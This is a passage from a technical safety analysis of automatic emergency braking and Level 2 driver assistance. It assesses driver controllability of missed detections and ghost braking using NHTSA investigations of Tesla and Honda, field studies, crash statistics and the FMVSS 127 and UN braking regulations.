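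Drivers do better when they can tell in advance where the assistance will fail. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to identify predictable failures. The drivers put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner when a failure was predictable than when it was not. Drivers are less able to prepare in this way for the failures of a learned detector. They can learn that the assistance ignores traffic lights, but not which combination of clothing, posture and shadow will make the detector miss a pedestrian.

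### Whether people come to rely on the function

People may change how they drive once they have a safety function, which researchers call behavioural adaptation. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a study in which adaptive cruise control failed without warning as the car ahead braked. Drivers using it braked later than drivers using plain cruise control, who had no reason to wait for the car to act because plain cruise control holds a set speed and never slows for traffic.

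Lee and colleagues, however, cite three simulator studies that found no major difference in hazard perception between manual and Level 2 driving. In one, participants pressed a button whenever they noticed a hazard during a 40-minute drive. The manual and Level 2 groups did about equally well overall, but the Level 2 group's performance declined more as the drive went on. Lee and colleagues' own experiment found one advantage of assistance. When a pedestrian approached from the left and stopped before the kerb, drivers with Level 2 looked at her half a second earlier than manual drivers did.

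These results are compatible with the crashes on the test track if assistance delays action more than it impairs perception. A button press shows that someone has noticed a hazard, but not that they would brake for it. Manual drivers in the Leeds simulator were also more likely to brake or steer for pedestrians who stayed off the road.

The case that drivers adapt is weaker for AEB alone. Drivers with only AEB still steer and work the pedals, and may go for years without feeling it intervene, so they have little chance to learn from experience to rely on it. Someone who has read that the car brakes by itself could still take more risks with a phone. Experiments with Level 2 assistance don't settle whether drivers do this, because their participants had much less to do. A carmaker that claims C1 for AEB should therefore compare how often the same drivers look away with the function on and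 off.

### Autopilot and stopped emergency vehicles

The best-known field evidence concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 function. In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating crashes in which cars using Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles stopped at earlier accidents. In June 2022, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, which covered an estimated 830,000 cars.

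NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes 16 crashes with emergency and road-maintenance vehicles, all on controlled-access highways. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible for an average of 8 seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with detailed driver data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, and none took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact.

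Other functions did not reliably make up for Autopilot's failures either. A forward collision warning sounded in most of the 16 crashes, but only immediately before impact, and AEB intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before the collision.

The investigation expanded well beyond emergency vehicles before it closed in April 2024. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, object or person in its path. For 109 of these, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

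| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

Investigators could also establish how drivers responded in 135 crashes. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Lack of time explains few of these crashes. At 110 km/h, a car needs about 52 metres to stop with full braking, so a driver who sees a stationary vehicle 5 seconds ahead has more than 3 seconds to start braking.

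These figures can't provide a controllability class, because every driver in them crashed. The class depends on the share who fail among all drivers whose assistance misses an obstacle, and nobody counts the encounters that end well. Some encounters certainly do end well. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes drivers who stepped in when their car accelerated toward a train or headed for a building, and one who avoided an object in the road only because a passenger pointed it out. The number of crashes is also uncertain. NHTSA found that Tesla largely receives data only on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to the police.

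In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, acknowledging that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with stronger controls on driver engagement. On the day NHTSA closed investigation EA22-002, it opened a new one into whether the update worked, partly because of 20 later crashes. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The new investigation still appeared to be open in early December 2026.

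In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which relies only on cameras. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine incidents in conditions such as glare. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and any alert about the cameras came only just before impact. The same weakness that caused the miss therefore also deprived the driver of a timely warning.

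In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners add to existing cars with a device from comma.ai. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that five cars equipped with openpilot had hit stopped or slow vehicles in their lane. The agency has confirmed that the system was on in several of these crashes but has not established why they happened.

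### What driver monitoring changes

A carmaker can help justify a better controllability class by monitoring the driver. Sensors in the steering wheel detect whether someone is holding it, and a cabin camera can detect where the driver is looking. If the driver ignores reminders, the car can give stronger warnings or stop assisting.

Having hands on the wheel is weak evidence that a driver is ready. It made no difference to the crash rate on the Swedish test track, and all eleven drivers in the emergency-vehicle crashes met the hands-on-wheel requirement. The requirement may still help in some situations, since Lee and colleagues cite a recent study in which drivers reacted faster to unannounced failures with their hands on the wheel. It could be more useful when the car steers wrongly, because the driver can resist the movement at once.

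Cameras address a more important problem, but only part of it. Weitzel's way of weighting attentive and distracted drivers gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose drivers look away 20% of the time, and avert the harm in 97% of cases when looking and 50% when not:

0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 50% = 87.6%.

This is C3. If monitoring reduces the time drivers spend looking away to 5%, the share rises to 94.7%, which is C2. But if only 72% of attentive drivers cope, as on the test track, the event stays in C3 even with perfect attention. Victor and colleagues found that reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel but did not prevent the crashes. They conclude that carmakers should either design automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakably clear to drivers that they must take an active part.

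Monitoring could also identify drivers who are likely to react late. Pipkorn and colleagues report that, in the same experiments, 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. Drivers who responded slowly to reminders were also at higher risk. A car could end the assistance early when it detects these signs, but carmakers would have to test how many capable drivers this would affect.

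The design of the assistance also matters. NHTSA found that Autopilot resisted manual steering and switched its steering off when the driver overcame that resistance. Comparable systems let the driver steer and then resumed assisting, which makes it easier for drivers to stay involved. The agency called Tesla an outlier that combined weak driver monitoring with few limits on how drivers could use the assistance.

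If a carmaker lowers the controllability class because the car monitors the driver, the monitor becomes part of the safety argument and has to work in the dark, when the driver wears sunglasses and when the camera is blocked. After the Autopilot recall, NHTSA tested updated cars with the cabin camera obscured and found no difference in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

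### Which class is defensible

The evidence supports different classes for AEB and Level 2 assistance, and for hazards that appear early or late.

| Function | Situation when the function misses the hazard | Defensible class |
|---|---|---|
| AEB alone | Pedestrian in clear view for at least 4 seconds | C1 |
| AEB alone | Pedestrian steps out 2 seconds ahead | C2 with test evidence, otherwise C3 |
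| AEB alone | Driver has still not reacted when AEB should brake | C3 |
| Level 2 | Stationary object appears 3 seconds ahead | C3 |
| Level 2 | Stationary object in view for at least 5 seconds | C3, or C2 with test evidence |

The C1 rating is a judgement based on everyday experience with cars that lack AEB, because a trial large enough to confirm it is hardly practical. It also assumes that AEB does not make drivers less attentive. If a pedestrian steps out 2 seconds ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the driver has about 1.2 seconds to start full braking. Many drivers would manage this, particularly if they had seen her approach, but it is doubtful that 90% would if she surprised them.

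For Level 2 assistance, a long view of the obstacle is not enough to justify C2, because the drivers in many of the Autopilot crashes had a long view and still crashed. A carmaker would need trials with people who have used the assistance long enough to trust it, including some whose attention has lapsed despite the monitoring. Without such evidence, missing a pedestrian under Level 2 assistance is rated S3, E3 and C3, which gives ASIL C. If AEB alone misses the same pedestrian, the rating is ASIL A, provided she was in clear view.

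## Whether drivers and following traffic can control ghost braking

The illustrative C3 rating for SMIRK's ghost braking applies to a function that always brakes at full force. Many production functions brake more gently or for a shorter time, so both the driver and the driver behind have a better chance of preventing a collision. The driver can usually override the braking with the accelerator.

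### The driver in front and the driver behind

The driver of the braking car has to realise that the road is clear, which takes longer than noticing that the car is slowing. Sudden braking usually means danger, so a sensible driver looks for a hazard before overriding it. The driver's foot may already be on the accelerator with AEB alone, but it may be resting on the floor under adaptive cruise control.

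Overriding the braking can also take time. In *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024), a letter to Honda about false emergency braking, NHTSA asks whether a driver has to release the accelerator fully before a new press can cancel the braking. If so, a driver already pressing the pedal must lift off and press again while the car slows. Carmakers have a reason to require a deliberate press, because a frightened driver may hit the accelerator by mistake just before a real collision.

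Drivers often slow early because they see a queue or a red light further on. Ghost braking has no visible cause, so the driver behind can respond only to the brake lights of the car ahead and a gap that is already shrinking.

### How much of the gap the follower loses

Suppose both cars travel at the same speed, and the follower copies the front car's braking exactly, but later. The delay covers noticing the brake lights, moving the foot and building up brake force. Both cars cover the same distance while they brake. But the follower spends the length of the delay at the old speed, while the front car spends the same length of time at the new, lower speed. The gap therefore shrinks by

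lost gap = speed drop × delay.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) with a 30-metre gap, a headway of one second, and the follower starts braking 1.5 seconds after the front car. If the front car slows by 9 metres per second (about 20 mph), the gap shrinks by 13.5 metres to 16.5 metres. If the front car stops completely, the follower needs a gap of 45 metres but has only 30.

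In that collision, the front car brakes fully at 9 metres per second squared. It loses 13.5 metres per second in the 1.5 seconds before the follower brakes, and the gap shrinks to about 20 metres. Both cars then slow equally, so the closing speed stays at 13.5 metres per second (49 km/h). The follower closes the remaining gap in another 1.5 seconds and hits the front car while it is still moving.

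The largest speed drop that a follower can absorb is the gap divided by the delay. The table also shows a delay of 2.25 seconds, which includes the 0.75 seconds that Weitzel attributes to a long glance away.

| Headway at 30 m/s | Gap | Largest drop, delay 1.5 s | Largest drop, delay 2.25 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 15 m | 10 m/s | 6.7 m/s |
| 0.7 s | 21 m | 14 m/s | 9.3 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 30 m | 20 m/s | 13.3 m/s |
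| 1.8 s | 54 m | any, including a full stop | 24 m/s |

Weitzel's airfield trials used the headway in the last row, which helps explain why most of his attentive drivers coped. His trials could not include drivers like those in the first two rows.

The following vehicle does not always brake exactly as hard as the car in front. A loaded truck, or a car on a wet road, may manage only 6 metres per second squared when the front car brakes at 9. The gap then shrinks by a further 2 metres if the front car slows by 9 metres per second, but by a further 25 metres if it stops. If the front car brakes gently, the follower can brake harder and lose less of the gap. For example, if the front car takes three seconds to slow by 9 metres per second and the follower brakes twice as hard, the gap shrinks by about 7 metres instead of 13.5.

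The front driver's override helps by limiting how much speed the car loses. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to cancel full braking, the car slows by 13.5 metres per second and the gap to the follower shrinks by about 20 metres. A follower one second behind avoids a collision, and one 0.7 seconds behind avoids it by less than a metre. If the function brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by only about 7 metres with the same override.

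Braking authority therefore largely determines the controllability class. It also affects severity, because the closing speed cannot exceed the speed that the braking car loses unless the follower accelerates. A function that can slow the car by at most 9 metres per second cannot, in that case, cause a rear-end collision at a closing speed above about 32 km/h.

In dense traffic, more than one driver has to react. Each gap in a line of cars shrinks by the speed drop times the following driver's delay. If 99% of drivers cope and they react independently, all ten drivers in a line of closely following cars cope in about 90% of cases. The event would still be C1, because the class depends on the share of people who cope, not the share of events that end well.

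### Tesla's speed drops under cruise control

In February 2022, NHTSA opened investigation PE22-002 into ghost braking in Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y. The opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2022), mentions 354 complaints over nine months. Some owners reported several events in a single drive.

The agency closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. By then it covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reported incidents, most of them from Tesla's own records. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), in a typical report the car slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

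The distances involved are consistent with that outcome. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, a speed drop of 10 to 20 mph shortens the gap to the car behind by about 7 to 13 metres. At 70 mph and a headway of one second, the gap is 31 metres, so most following drivers had room to spare. NHTSA likewise concluded that the gap did not shrink enough to lead to a collision.

This is much more evidence than any track trial could produce. If another car was close behind in only 300 of the 25,900 incidents, just over 1%, the absence of collisions would provide the 299 successes needed to support C1. The following drivers were also nearly all different people, and none knew that anyone would later examine the event.

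But the incidents are not a random sample. A driver who is hit from behind may blame the other driver and never report the braking. Publicity also affected the number of complaints, which rose around a Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and media reports. Still, drivers have more reason to complain about a crash than a fright, so if collisions had been common, some should have appeared among so many reports.

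The result applies to the functions NHTSA investigated, which were adaptive cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. The agency treats this braking as separate from AEB. In these cars, AEB also operates when the assistance is off, and it gives visible and audible warnings when it intervenes. NHTSA found a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but states that closing the case is not a finding that no safety defect exists.

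In February and March 2022, Tesla released two software updates to address unexpected slowing. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates probably contributed, though fading publicity may explain part of the decline.

### Honda's emergency brake and the reported crashes

Honda's case concerns AEB itself, which the company calls the Collision Mitigation Braking System. On 21 February 2022, NHTSA began investigating an estimated 1.7 million Accord and CR-V vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) lists 278 complaints and 6 crashes. In 2024, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA24-002, and added later model years. The analysis covered more than 3 million vehicles, according to CBT News.

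When NHTSA upgraded its investigation, it had counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may relate to false braking, from all sources and after removing duplicates. These are allegations, and the totals do not show how many of the crashes were rear-end collisions. Even if every crash injured someone, at least 46 injury incidents involved no reported crash, so the braking alone appears to have hurt some people.

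A second engineering analysis, EA25-002, covers an estimated 295,125 Honda Insight and Passport vehicles. NHTSA had 475 reports when it opened the analysis in January 2025, three of which alleged a crash. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists three injury incidents in its table but two in its text.

Complaints that owners sent directly to NHTSA allow a rough comparison between the manufacturers, because all of them came through the same channel.

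| Investigation | Function | Complaints to NHTSA | Complaints alleging a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, PE22-002 | cruise control and Level 2 assistance | 1,182 | 0 |
| Honda, EA24-002 | AEB | 1,294 | 31 (2.4%) |
| Honda, EA25-002 | AEB | 106 | 3 (2.8%) |

If Tesla owners had alleged crashes as often as Accord and CR-V owners did, about 28 of their complaints would have mentioned one. The difference is too large to be due to chance. Stronger braking is a plausible reason, but the Tesla reports also came mainly from highways, while AEB can brake falsely in town, where cars follow at shorter distances. Tesla's publicity may also have attracted more complaints about mild events.

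The 2.4% does not measure controllability either, because the complaints are consistent with both C2 and C3. If another vehicle was close behind in a fifth of the reported Honda events and every alleged crash was a rear-end collision, 12% of the followers failed to avoid a crash, which is C3. But people who were only startled complain less often than people who crashed. If only one in ten of the harmless events led to a complaint, the failure rate falls to about 1.2%, which is C2.

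NHTSA asked Honda for better data on each incident, including the speed before and after the braking, its duration, the greatest deceleration the car commanded and whether anyone alleged a crash. An analyst could use those figures to calculate how much the gap to the following vehicle shrank each time. American Honda supplied the data in August 2024 in a file marked as confidential.

Honda told the agency that some customers may not have understood the system and its limits. But many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal. Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026) reports that, in a class action over the same system, a federal jury rejected the owners' contract claims on 31 March 2026 but could not agree on a claim under California consumer law. The contract verdict provides little evidence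 of whether following drivers can cope with the braking.

Honda then announced a software update for 2018 to 2020 Accords and 2017 to 2019 CR-Vs. The first version of American Honda's *Product Update* (2026), a dealer bulletin dated 24 July, attributes unexpected deceleration to "software programming issues". The second version, issued a week later, instead says the update aims to "enhance driver experience". Both versions list the same program numbers, so Honda seems to have changed the description and not the software.

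According to the second version, the update changes when the car slows or by how much, and it covers cruise control and road departure mitigation as well as AEB, so it may reduce both the number of false activations and the harm each can cause. The update does not cover the newer Accords and CR-Vs in EA24-002, or the Insight and Passport. Both engineering analyses appeared to be open in early December 2026.

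### What is known about the cause

None of these investigations has publicly established that a learned detector caused the braking. The evidence is strongest for Tesla, whose camera software relies on neural networks. Many owners reported ghost braking in sunshine, with shadows on the road. NHTSA also found that some of the behaviour in the company's data coincided with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. A camera network that mistakes shadows for obstacles would fit both observations, but the agency did not name a cause.

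Much less is public about Honda's system. It combines a radar with a camera, and "software programming issues" could mean a poorly trained classifier, a badly chosen threshold or an ordinary programming error. NHTSA (2022) asked the company how glare, fog, bridges, steel plates and guard rails affect the system. In 2024 it added questions about misaligned sensors and interference from other cars' radars. The agency wanted to check these as possible causes, but Honda does not identify one in its public answers.

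Ghost braking does not require learned perception. In the US appeals case *In re Nissan N. Am., Inc. Litig*, the owners' expert called the radar the "root cause" of false braking in Nissan cars. Nissan acknowledged that an incorrect radar prompt could be a safety hazard, but argued that the case involved dozens of products in many versions.

A radar echo and a misread shadow can produce the same speed drop, so the cause of ghost braking makes no difference to the driver behind. The cause does matter for the remedy and for how often the braking recurs. A misaligned radar affects one car until a workshop adjusts it, whereas a weakness in a trained network affects every car with that software that drives the same stretch of road.

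### Whether cars with AEB are struck from behind more often

Crash statistics do not depend on which drivers choose to complain. If false braking often led to collisions, other vehicles should run into cars with AEB more often than into similar cars without it. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, examined police-reported crashes in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (2017).

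Cars with both a collision warning and AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often than cars without them, but were struck from behind 20% more often. Cars with AEB that works only at low speed were struck from behind 12% less often.

The 20% increase includes more than ghost braking. A car that stops in time for a real obstacle can still be hit by the car behind, and without AEB it might have hit something itself. In a collision between two cars, one strikes and the other is struck, so both kinds of involvement start from about the same number. For every 100 of each, AEB prevents 50 cases of striking and adds 20 of being struck. If correct braking explained the whole increase, two in five prevented collisions would have led to a collision from behind instead. That seems high, so false activations, late and hard braking after a warning, or differences in where the equipped cars travel may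 explain part of the increase.

The result for low-speed AEB is consistent with braking authority being important, since a function that acts only at low speed can remove little speed. This is only indirect evidence, because low-speed systems also have fewer opportunities to brake falsely. Overall, involvements fall from 200 (100 striking and 100 struck) to 170, so the increase in struck involvements justifies limiting false braking but not doing without AEB.

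### City buses and standing passengers

For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, Gong and Wang (2026) studied 20 Volvo buses on regular routes in London. In 3,160 recordings, they found 123 AEB activations above 10 km/h during which the bus decelerated at 1.5 metres per second squared or more.

They classed an activation as a candidate false positive if the TTC was above a threshold, which was 1.4 seconds at low speed and rose with speed, or if the driver did not brake within 1.2 seconds. Of the 123 activations, 63 (51%) were candidates. One bus accounted for 27 of them, which may point to a problem with its sensors, software version or route.

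The 51% depends heavily on the rules used to classify activations. In 21 of the 63 cases, the only ground for calling the activation false was that the driver had not braked, but a driver who failed to notice a real danger would not have braked either. If these 21 are not counted as false, the share falls to 34%. The radar had no target ahead in 60 activations, but the rules treated 43 of them as justified, mostly because the driver was braking anyway. Counting those 43 as false raises the share from 51% to 86%. Gong and Wang had video of only one event, a justified activation, so they could not confirm any of the false ones.

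An activation at a high time to collision (TTC) is not necessarily ghost braking in the sense relevant to hazard analysis. In 38 cases, the bus had a real object ahead, on average 10.6 metres away, with a mean TTC of 1.9 seconds. Some of these activations may have come too early for an object that the bus was about to hit.

Drivers pressed the accelerator in 23 of the 63 candidate cases and in only one of the other 60. They were not overriding automatic braking, because the recordings come from a shadow mode in which AEB was not actively intervening. The pedal use shows that these drivers saw no danger, but it doesn't show whether they could have cancelled real braking. The comparison is also partly circular, because not braking was one of the grounds for calling an event false, and a driver who is accelerating is usually not braking.

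Gong and Wang based the brake model in their thesis on track tests with a similar bus. The deceleration requested by the AEB rises by 4.5 m/s² each second, up to a maximum of 5 m/s², and the brakes deliver about 78% of it. In real braking, the bus would therefore reach about 0.4 g, three times the 0.13 g at which unsupported passengers lost their balance in experiments cited by the Federal Transit Administration. The deceleration would also build up at about 0.36 g per second, slightly above the limit of 0.3 g per second recommended in the agency's study.

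Neither the bus driver nor the driver behind can do much to protect standing passengers from ghost braking. The braking passes 0.13 g within about half a second, before the bus driver could recognise the false activation and override it or a standing passenger could regain balance. About half of the activations occurred at 20 to 35 km/h, when people routinely stand in the aisle. C3 is the only plausible controllability class for passengers without a handhold.

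The same braking is much less dangerous for traffic behind the bus. The qualifying braking lasted 0.64 seconds on average. At 3.9 metres per second squared, the bus would slow by at most 2.5 metres per second in that time, and a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would get less than 4 metres closer to the bus before reacting.

### Limits on speed reduction, duration and override

Since the speed drop matters so much, developers can make ghost braking easier to control without improving the detector, for example by capping the speed that a single activation may remove. With a cap of 9 metres per second, a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 30 metres per second still hits it at 21. The braking removes about half of the collision energy, because energy depends on the square of the speed, but full braking without the cap might have prevented the collision.

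In town, a cap high enough to protect pedestrians leaves following drivers little margin. A car at 50 km/h that slows by 9 metres per second hits a pedestrian at about 18 km/h, well below the speeds at which severe injuries become common. But a driver following one second behind has a gap of only 13.9 metres and loses 13.5 metres of it. To make ghost braking easy to control, with as much margin for that driver as on the motorway, the cap would have to fall in proportion to speed, to about 4 metres per second. The car would then hit the pedestrian at about 35 km/h, which can cause serious injuries.

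One way to reduce this conflict is to limit how long the function brakes without confirmation. It could brake fully for half a second, which allows 15 more images at 30 images a second, then continue only if those images or a second sensor confirm the obstacle. A false activation that ends there reduces the car's speed by 4.5 metres per second and the follower's gap by about 7 metres. Full braking continues for a real pedestrian if the confirmation succeeds, but if the camera loses her during that half second, the limit turns a correct activation into a missed detection.

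Limiting each activation is also not enough if the function can immediately start another. Two half-second activations in quick succession remove as much speed as one that lasts a full second. Developers therefore have to limit the total speed reduction over a longer period, or block a second activation until the first has been checked against other sensors.

An override is the least certain of these measures, because it works only if the driver decides quickly that the car is wrong. The Tesla reports suggest that it is still useful against prolonged, moderate braking. For full braking, a carmaker would need trials that measure how long surprised drivers take to cancel it. Those trials should include drivers using cruise control with their feet off the pedals, and should measure how often drivers cancel justified braking.

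A cap on braking improves the rating only if the function cannot exceed it. Software separate from the detector can check each braking command against the cap, much as the limiter in Werling and colleagues' lane-keeping example restricts steering force. This software must then be developed to the strict grade that uncapped braking would require, but the detector needs to meet only the grade for braking within the cap.

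### Ghost braking rated by braking authority

The ratings below assume that another vehicle is close behind for more than 10% of driving time, which gives an exposure rating of E4. For the bus, the E4 rating is based on how often passengers are standing.

| False braking that the function can command | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEB, full braking to a standstill from motorway speed | S2 | E4 | C3 | ASIL C |
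| AEB, full braking capped at 9 m/s, on a motorway | S1 | E4 | C2 | ASIL A |
| AEB, full braking capped at 9 m/s, in town | S1 | E4 | C3 | ASIL B |
| Cruise control, a loss of 10 to 20 mph with override | S1 | E4 | C1 | QM |
| City bus, about 0.4 g with standing passengers | S2 | E4 | C3 | ASIL C |

The S2 rating for uncapped AEB assumes a following driver who looks away and starts braking after 2.25 seconds. That driver hits the front car at a closing speed of about 73 km/h, and if the two cars weigh the same, each has a delta-V of about 36 km/h. A follower who never brakes hits it at 84 km/h, and an analyst who considers that plausible would choose S3, which gives ASIL D. The C3 rating is based on the kinematics and on Weitzel's results for full braking, because the Honda complaints are not enough to determine the controllability class.

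With the cap, the closing speed is at most 32 km/h, so if the two cars have equal mass, each has a delta-V of about 16 km/h. The severity bands for frontal impacts would rate this S0, but whiplash is common in rear impacts, so S1 is the safer rating. A motorcyclist at that speed could suffer S2 injuries, but if exposure to motorcycles following closely is rated E3, the grades stay the same.

The C2 rating for capped braking on a motorway is an estimate. An attentive following driver fails to avoid a collision only if the gap is below 13.5 metres, and one who looks away fails below about 20 metres. Where more than 10% of drivers follow that closely, the rating rises to C3 and the grade becomes ASIL B. The cruise-control rating has the best field evidence, but it applies only to functions that slow the car no more than the Teslas did and that drivers can override as easily.

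A carmaker may find in its records that false AEB activations nearly always end within half a second, long before the car stops. That is a good reason to expect few collisions, but it doesn't justify rating an uncapped function as if it were capped. The brief activations end because the false object disappears from the detector's output, but a painted figure or a road sign can stay in view until the car has stopped.

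## How braking regulations test for misses and false activations

Braking regulations cover the same two hazards as a HARA, but with a pass-or-fail test for each. In the test for missed detections, a car drives at a target and must brake for it. In the test for false activations, the car drives past or over something harmless and must not brake.

### What cars must avoid under FMVSS 127

NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) in May 2024. It requires AEB on new cars, vans, pickups and small buses up to 4,536 kg. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives a year.

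The car must not touch the target. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the online text of the regulation as of August 2026, gives these speeds for approaching another vehicle.

| Vehicle ahead | AEB alone | Driver also brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 10 to 80 km/h | 70 to 100 km/h |
| Moving at 20 km/h | 40 to 80 km/h | 70 to 100 km/h |
| Braking at 0.3 to 0.5 g, 12 to 40 metres ahead | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |

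In the tests in the last column, a robot presses the brake pedal one second after the collision warning. The pedestrian tests go up to 65 km/h, in daylight and in the dark, with mannequins that cross the road, stand in the lane or walk along it. In one test, parked cars hide the pedestrian at first. The function also has to operate at higher speeds, up to 145 km/h for vehicles and 73 km/h for pedestrians, but NHTSA does not test how well it performs at those speeds.

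None of the tests includes a cyclist. The League of American Bicyclists criticised this omission when NHTSA proposed the rule, according to Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule But Its Not Strong Enough Advocates Warn* (2023).

### A steel plate and two parked cars

FMVSS 127 has two tests for false activation, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate, 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick, of the kind road workers lay across a trench. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The car fails if automatic braking adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 metres per second squared) or more to the deceleration from the driver's braking.

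This limit applies only to peak deceleration, not to how long the braking lasts. A car that braked at 0.24 g for three seconds would pass, although it would slow by about 16 mph, which is within the range Tesla owners typically reported.

The *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* from 4activeSystems, which makes test equipment, lists six types of scenario for missed detections, three with a vehicle ahead and three with a pedestrian. There are two types for false activations. The imbalance is greater than six to two, because testers can choose from wide ranges of speed and distance in the missed-detection tests, while each false-activation test has one fixed arrangement of objects.

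Neither false-activation test targets the errors typical of a learned detector. The steel plate is mainly a problem for radar. The parked cars are real, so the function can detect them correctly and only has to recognise that they are outside its path. A camera network that mistakes shadows for obstacles could pass both tests. NHTSA also excludes several likely triggering conditions. It tests on a dry, even surface, without rain or fog, and never toward a low sun or beneath a bridge or overhead sign.

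A pass is also weak evidence about how often the function fails. A car that brakes for one steel plate in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single run. As with the driver trials, it would take 299 runs without a failure to show at 95% confidence that the car brakes for fewer than one plate in 100. The result would apply only to steel plates.

In its reply to carmakers' objections, NHTSA (2024) acknowledges that the two false-activation tests are not comprehensive. It chose them because it believes they represent the most common scenarios and known engineering problems. The agency leaves other false activations to its defect investigations, such as those into Tesla and Honda.

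### The UN regulations on emergency braking and supervised assistance

UN Regulation 152, which the European Union applies to cars and vans, is less demanding about collisions than the US rule. A car has to avoid a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 40 km/h. At 60 km/h, the highest test speed, it is allowed to hit the vehicle at up to 35 km/h. Testers can repeat a failed run, and the regulation permits a small share of failures. Amendments have since added cyclist tests, which the US rule doesn't have.

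UN Regulation 152 assesses false activations more through documents than through driving tests. It requires manufacturers to design the function so that it brakes only when a collision is imminent, and it lists a few situations to examine, such as turning at a junction with oncoming traffic. The manufacturer explains to the approval authority how the function handles each situation and supplies evidence, which can come from simulation, a test track or the road. This approach can cover situations that are hard to stage on a track, but its value depends on how critically the authority examines the evidence. Neither UN Regulation 152 nor FMVSS 127 limits the number of false activations per kilometre on the road.

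UN Regulation 171 applies to Level 2 assistance, which it calls driver control assistance systems. The system must monitor whether the driver is still engaged, and the driver must be able to override it at any time. The manufacturer must show that drivers can control what the system does, including when it fails or reaches its limits. But the regulation sets no minimum share of drivers who must manage this, such as the 90% for C2, so approval does not establish a controllability class. Later amendments extended the regulation to manoeuvres that the system starts by itself, which the driver must judge without having requested them.

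### Whether avoiding contact causes more false activations

After NHTSA adopted FMVSS 127, Toyota, Volkswagen and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, petitioned the agency to change it. They argued that avoiding all contact at high speed forces the car to brake earlier, when a collision is less certain, and that this will cause more false activations and rear-end crashes. Toyota added that no system can predict what the driver ahead intends to do. Volkswagen pointed out that a pedestrian may change course after the car has started to brake.

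The argument is right about speed. With full braking at 9 metres per second squared, a car at 40 km/h can avoid a stopped vehicle by braking at a TTC of 0.6 seconds, while a car at 80 km/h has to brake at 1.2 seconds. A driver who swerves hard can move two metres sideways in about 0.9 seconds. At 80 km/h, AEB therefore has to brake while the driver could still steer around the vehicle, and it will sometimes brake when the driver was about to swerve.

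Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, but this would barely change when the car has to brake. Braking from 10 km/h to a standstill takes 0.43 metres, and a car at 80 km/h covers that distance in 0.02 seconds. If early braking is the problem, lowering the top test speed would help far more.

Variation between runs is a better reason for early braking. The Alliance estimates that conditions such as road temperature can change the stopping distance by 2.5 to 3 metres or more. To pass every run, a carmaker has to allow for this by braking earlier, and at 80 km/h an extra 3 metres means braking 0.14 seconds earlier. The petitioners therefore proposed that a car should pass if it succeeds in, for example, five runs out of seven. A car that avoids contact in 90% of runs would pass under that rule 97% of the time, but would have only a 48% chance of succeeding in all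 seven. NHTSA rejected the proposal. It argued that its older brake standard allows several attempts because human test drivers vary in how well they brake, and that this variation is absent when AEB or a robot applies the brakes.

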